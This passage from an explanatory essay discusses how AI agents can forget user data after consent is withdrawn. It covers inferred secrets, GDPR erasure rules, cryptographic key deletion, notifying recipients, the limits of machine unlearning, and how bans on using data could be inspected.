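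One of the invented users asks the assistant to forget that their company hired a firm owned by the finance chief's wife. No single message reveals this, but it can be inferred from four links: the company hired the firm, a certain woman owns it, she is married to a certain man, and he is the finance chief. Two messages support each link, so deleting both messages for any one link protects the secret. With twenty candidates, the clean-up found and deleted two of the eight messages, but they belonged to different links, so each link still had at least one. With thirty candidates, it could have broken the first link, but the model didn't select the second of that link's two messages. The clean-up succeeded only when it had fifty candidates.

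Secrets like this were the hardest to remove, even though they needed slightly fewer deletions than the others. The messages shared names with the request but hardly any other words, so a search based on similar meaning ranked some of them below 100th. Zhang and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, following the names instead, since every clue in this example mentioned a person or firm directly connected to one in the request.

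Across all of these variations, each additional clue that the clean-up removed lowered recovery by about 13 percentage points:

share recoverable ≈ 13 × (8.2 − number of clues removed)

By this formula, recovery reaches zero only when about eight clues, nearly all of them, are gone, although three well-chosen deletions would be enough for the average secret. The clean-up was removing clues more or less as it found them, without working out which combinations it still had to break. A recovery rate of 44% corresponds to about five clues removed, so roughly half of the ten extra deletions would have been messages unrelated to the secret.

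### Letting the user choose what to lose

A better clean-up would show Ana which of her messages still reveal the secret and ask what to do with them. Consent works better here than it does for inferences, because she has already named the secret and the agent can ask about it without revealing anything new to her. Of the three messages about her budget, she could keep the one about rent and delete the other two. If she needed all three, she could have the agent use them only for her budget, though they would stay in its memory.

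This would be tedious for a secret with eight clues, and Ana might reasonably not care about most of them. It would also depend on a search that can find the clues. Until such a search works well, the agent would be more honest to say that it has deleted her message and everything it made from it, but that her other messages may still imply the same thing.

Developers usually report only how accurate, fast and cheap their memory systems are, so buyers have little information for comparing how well products delete what they remember. Goel and colleagues list reliable deletion as a requirement for memory systems and include a test of it in HEAMS. Mila and Mozilla have published a standard form on which a company can state what its system remembers and what users can delete. A company that fills it in should say which of the four outcomes its delete button produces.

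## Can withdrawn consent reach backups, recipients and trained models?

Suppose Ana's agent has deleted her message about depression and everything it derived from that message. By October, copies probably exist outside the agent's memory. The company behind the agent backs up its database every night. In June, the agent told a hotel's booking agent that she needed a quiet room because of her depression, and a receptionist read the note. The company may also have used her chats to train a newer model.

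### What European law requires

Under Article 7(3) of the GDPR, people can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. If Ana let the agent remember sensitive topics with one tap, the company can't make her write a letter to stop it. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier uses unlawful, so it doesn't affect the legality of the plans the agent made in spring. But the regulation counts storage as a use of data, so the company can't rely on her withdrawn consent to keep the note.

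The European Commission's *What if somebody withdraws their consent* gives the example of a client who cancels a newsletter. The business must delete the data it collected for the subscription, including the profile it built from the articles the client read. The summaries and guesses in an agent's memory seem comparable to that profile.

Under Article 17, withdrawn consent is one of six grounds for erasure, but it applies only if the company has no other legal basis for keeping the data. An airline can keep a ticket record that tax law requires. A company can also refuse if it needs the data for free expression, a legal obligation or public task, public health, archiving or research, or legal claims. As Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains in *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, Article 19 requires the company to tell each recipient of the data about the erasure,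 unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, and to name the recipients if Ana asks.

Organisations often struggle with these duties. In 2025, thirty-two European authorities investigated how organisations handle erasure, and 764 organisations answered their questionnaire. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) rates overall compliance as average. It lists backups among seven recurring problems, and the board is considering guidance on what erasing them "without undue delay" means. Some organisations also anonymised data badly instead of deleting it.

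Regulators have begun to apply these rules to agents. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (AEPD, 2026), a guide for organisations from Spain's data protection authority, recommends separate memories for separate purposes and strict retention periods. People's rights to see, correct and erase their data can extend to an agent's memories and logs, according to Inside Privacy's *Spanish supervisory authority issues detailed guidance on agentic AI and GDPR compliance*. In October 2026 the authority advised users not to give agents permanent authorisations and to review the agents' memory and history (Europa Press, *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA*, 2026). Avoiding permanent authorisations is sensible because Ana doesn't have to remember to withdraw a permission that expires after the booking.

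*What your agent remembers, and for how long* (2026), by the software vendor Unless, reports that in July the French regulator listed persistent memory among four areas of risk, in an exploratory note that set no requirements. The Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (2026) warn that when data is spread across model parameters, logs and memory systems, it may be hard to determine who is responsible for erasing it.

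### When a court forbids deletion

A court order can stop a company from deleting data. On 13 May 2025, in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, US magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, and to keep them separate. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days. Someone who deleted a chat about depression that June would have seen it disappear while OpenAI kept a copy for the lawsuit. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended that September, but it still had to keep the logs it had already set aside.

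European law might not excuse a company that refused to erase data because of such an order. The exception for legal obligations covers only obligations under EU or member-state law, so the company would have to rely on the exception for legal claims.

The order prevented erasure, but it didn't require ChatGPT to use the preserved chats in its answers. A company under such an order can still stop using a person's data when they withdraw consent.

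### Backups and the cost of destroying keys

Backups are designed to survive deletion, so they still hold data that Ana has deleted. A company can let old backups expire and keep a list of deletions to repeat if it restores one. But until a backup expires, anyone who steals it can read what Ana deleted.

Cryptographic erasure avoids this by encrypting the data from the start and later destroying the key. The backup still contains the scrambled text, but nobody can read it. Linera, the system that *Forget the Lineage* introduced in November 2026, extends this to everything an agent derives from a message. It calculates the key for each derived record from the keys of its parents, meaning everything the model had in its context when it wrote the record:

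key of record = H(keys of all its parents, a secret number for this record)

H is a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. If Ana's message is a parent of her weekly plan, and the plan is a parent of a later note, destroying the message's key makes all three unreadable without the software having to find the copies.

Linera calculates its message keys from one master secret instead of storing each key separately. It calculates two new secrets from the master secret, then two from each of those, and so on, until there is one for each message. Suppose there are eight messages and Ana wants to forget the third. The software destroys the master secret and every secret on the way down to message 3. It keeps one secret for messages 1 and 2, one for message 4, and one for messages 5 to 8. It can still calculate every key except the one for message 3.

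To test this, the researchers planted 71 secrets in ten long conversations and had a seven-billion-parameter model write the memory. They then deleted the messages containing the secrets and gave a simulated attacker every file and all the current keys. After ordinary deletion, the attacker recovered 70 secrets. When each record had its own unrelated key, the attacker still recovered 67, because the model had copied those secrets into other notes. With Linera, the attacker recovered none.

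#### How much else disappears

Linera also destroys notes that have nothing to do with the secret, like Ana's shopping list. If users forget a random share *p* of their messages, a record made from *f* messages survives only if none of those messages is among them. The chance of this is approximately

(1 − *p*)^*f*

If users forget 1% of messages, a record made from four messages has a 96% chance of surviving (0.99⁴), and one made from 200 has a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰).

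The measured losses were close to what this rule predicts. When the model summarised whole sessions and also read earlier summaries, each record depended on about 180 messages on average, and forgetting 1% of messages destroyed 73% of the records. When it wrote notes from four messages at a time, the loss was 3.8%.

The obvious remedy is therefore to write notes from a few messages at a time, which also improved the agent's answers. With these notes, the answers scored an average of 31.8 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answers, compared with 27.8 with session summaries. After 1% of messages were removed, the scores were 30.7 and 13.8. The system can also rewrite the lost notes from the remaining messages, which restored both scores. For the session summaries, this meant redoing 169 sessions, which took 19 minutes.

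Existing products may not be set up to handle withdrawn consent. Mem0 shows its model the last ten messages whenever it writes a note. In a trial with 60 messages, forgetting the secret ones left only 3 of 130 notes.

#### What the keys can't guarantee

Linera's guarantee assumes that nobody obtained the master secret before the request to forget. If last night's backup includes yesterday's master secret, whoever has that backup can read everything again. The researchers suggest keeping the secret in specialised hardware. But if the company keeps no spare copy and the hardware fails, every user whose secret it held loses all their stored memory.

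The mathematics shows that the forgotten data is unreadable without its key, but not that nobody copied the key. *Forget the Lineage* therefore seems to go too far when it argues that a company could show that no key exists anywhere. Linera also can't reach copies that left the system earlier, or other messages that imply the same secret, as the MemCut tests found. And a company under a preservation order couldn't lawfully destroy the keys to the chats it had to keep.

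### The hotel and its receptionist

The hotel received Ana's diagnosis in readable form, so destroying her agent's encryption keys won't affect the hotel's copy. The company behind her agent can ask the hotel to delete that copy, but only if the company knows the hotel has one.

The Council of Europe revised its draft guidelines in August 2026 and plans to adopt them in November. *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the revision recommends an inventory of every model, tool, memory store and data flow in a system, and that an organisation be able to revoke each agent's credentials without delay. A saved credential can otherwise keep granting access long after the user meant it to lapse, as Ding and colleagues point out. Revoking it would stop the hotel's agent from reading anything more, but the agent would keep what it had already learned.

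In principle, Ana's agent could send the hotel's agent the number of the record to delete, and the hotel could then delete it and everything derived from it. But Kochar and colleagues found that neither of the two main agent protocols had a field for privacy preferences, so companies would also have to agree on a format for withdrawals. The hotel might have good reason to keep the dates and the price for its accounts, but not to keep Ana's reason for wanting a quiet room.

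Requests also get lost as they pass from company to company. If the hotel has passed the note to a cleaning contractor, and the contractor has passed it to a scheduling service, each of them has to forward the request. If each request gets through 90% of the time, it will reach the fourth company in a chain only 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

The receptionist can't delete a memory, so the hotel can only tell them not to repeat it or treat Ana differently because of it.

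People who never dealt with the agent have even less control. The Data Protection Commission warned in *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (December 2026) that people who write to someone whose agent reads their messages probably don't know that the agent exists. Ana's sister never gave consent, so she has none to withdraw. She could ask for erasure on another ground, such as unlawful use, but only if she found out which company to ask.

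### What unlearning can show

An assistant's saved notes usually sit in something like an ordinary database, as Loomba and Leong point out, so a company can search for a row and delete it. But if the company trains a later model on Ana's chats, the chats also affect the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, where one person's data is much harder to find.

The best protection is to keep the data out of training. The Data Protection Commission says several companies had planned to train models on private messages their agents could reach, but committed not to after it intervened. Several also made commitments about especially sensitive data, such as health information, and talks about that data continue.

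If a company has already trained a model on Ana's chats, it can remove their influence with certainty by retraining the model without them. Doing this for every request is far too expensive. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a cheaper method, in which a company splits its data into parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their answers. To remove a chat, the company then retrains only the model trained on that chat. But this method suits small models better than a leading language model, which probably benefits from training on all the data together.

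Most other methods are approximate. They adjust the trained model until it stops outputting the unwanted information. Tests can show that the model no longer answers certain questions and still performs well on others, but they can't show that the information is gone.

In the 2024 study *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. Afterwards, the models retained 21% of the targeted knowledge on average. When the researchers stored the weights less precisely, a routine way to make models cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83%. A company could therefore test one version of a model and release another that retains far more of that knowledge. Hughes' 2026 report that information can still be recovered from models after unlearning suggests that the problem persists.

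Verifying that a model has forgotten a single person is especially hard. A convincing test would compare it with an otherwise identical model that was never trained on Ana's chats, but normally no such model exists. If the model's answer mentions Ana's depression, the model may have learned of it from her chats or inferred it from the question. If the answer doesn't mention it, the model may never have memorised it. Testers also need to know the secret to ask about it, so somebody has to keep a copy of the information Ana wanted erased.

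### Withdrawal as a ban on use

Where erasure fails, withdrawal can still mean something if it forbids future use, which is most of what Ana needs for her job hunt.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, distinguish permission to store something from what they call activation authority, which is permission for it to influence a later decision. A system may keep a document without being allowed to act on it. Data protection law has a similar idea, restriction of processing, under which a company may keep someone's data but, with a few exceptions, do nothing else with it. Article 19, whose wording survives in the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation*, requires a company to tell recipients about a restriction just as it must tell them about an erasure.

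For an agent, the ban would have to cover the fact that Ana is depressed as well as the note. If the software stops retrieving the note but the agent infers her depression from her Thursday appointments, the ban has failed. The ban should also prevent the agent from sharing the fact and the company from training on it.

Writing down a ban like this can reveal the information it is meant to protect. The instruction "never infer that Ana has depression" reveals that she has it. "Draw no conclusions about Ana's health" reveals less, but might also stop the agent from mentioning her gluten allergy to a restaurant. For notes that already exist, the software can avoid revealing their contents by listing only their record numbers.

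#### How each standard treats the ban

Under notice-and-consent, the ban follows from Ana's decision to withdraw consent, which she needn't explain. That is a strength, because her reasons may be as private as the diagnosis. But the ban covers only uses that depended on her consent. If the company relied on its legitimate interests instead, there is no consent to withdraw, and she would have to use a separate right to object. The hotel may also have its own privacy notice and legal grounds.

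Under contextual integrity, flows that depended on Ana's consent become inappropriate when she withdraws it, while others may continue. Her doctor can keep her diagnosis in her medical record, even if she wants it removed, because later treatment may depend on it. An employer shouldn't have the diagnosis whether or not she has withdrawn consent. The hotel learned about the diagnosis to arrange one stay, so it should stop using that information when she leaves, even if nobody forwards her request.

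Contextual integrity therefore gives better guidance about recipients, but it can fail to account for a user changing her mind. Ana may have been happy for her agent to consider her depression when planning her week. If she later objects, the norms for a personal assistant might still allow it, because only her wishes have changed. Contextual integrity can account for her objection only if one of the norms is that an assistant stops when its user tells it to, and that norm has the same effect as requiring consent.

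### Is a ban that nobody can check empty?

One objection is that Ana can't tell whether the company is obeying. If her agent stops suggesting demanding jobs, it may be using her diagnosis, or there may be few such jobs that week. The company has a commercial interest in keeping what it knows about her and can break its promise without anyone noticing, so the promise may be worth very little.

This objection is serious but weaker than it seems. If a promise were empty whenever nobody could fully verify it, a promise to erase the note would be empty too, because Ana can't check whether the company has erased it, and even an inspector can't prove that no copy exists anywhere.

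People also enforce bans on using knowledge that nobody can erase. An executive who knows that a merger is coming is not allowed to trade on it. Investigators can't read the executive's mind, but they can examine trades, emails and timing. They miss some cases, but the rule still changes what people do.

An agent with external memory should be easier to inspect than an executive, because the log needed to track lineage also records which notes the model received. The GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) already requires a company that relies on consent to be able to show that the person agreed. A regulator could reasonably expect similar evidence that the company respected a withdrawal. The log could contain record numbers instead of text, so that it doesn't become another copy of the secret.

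An inspector could also set up two identical test accounts, put a banned note in one of them, and compare the replies. Suppose the note would visibly affect 2% of replies if the software were still using it. The chance of catching this at least once in 150 replies is

1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 95%

If the note affected only one reply in a thousand, the inspector would need about 3,000 replies for the same chance. Replies also vary at random, so this method works best for obvious signs, such as an unprompted mention of therapy. It would be much worse at detecting a slight change in which jobs the agent recommends.

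Even a good inspection can't guarantee that the ban will hold. Chen and colleagues point out that one successful path proves an attack, while proving recovery requires dealing with every relevant point where the information could become active again. Inspections would therefore have to be repeated after each major change, as with deletion.

The objection is strongest for model weights. Software doesn't look up Ana's diagnosis in the weights, so there is no lookup to log. The model uses its weights for every reply, and nobody can say which replies depend on something it learned from her. A promise to keep using the model without using what it learned from Ana therefore means almost nothing. Leaving her chats out of the next model is a more meaningful promise, because an inspector can check the training data and the old model will eventually go out of use.
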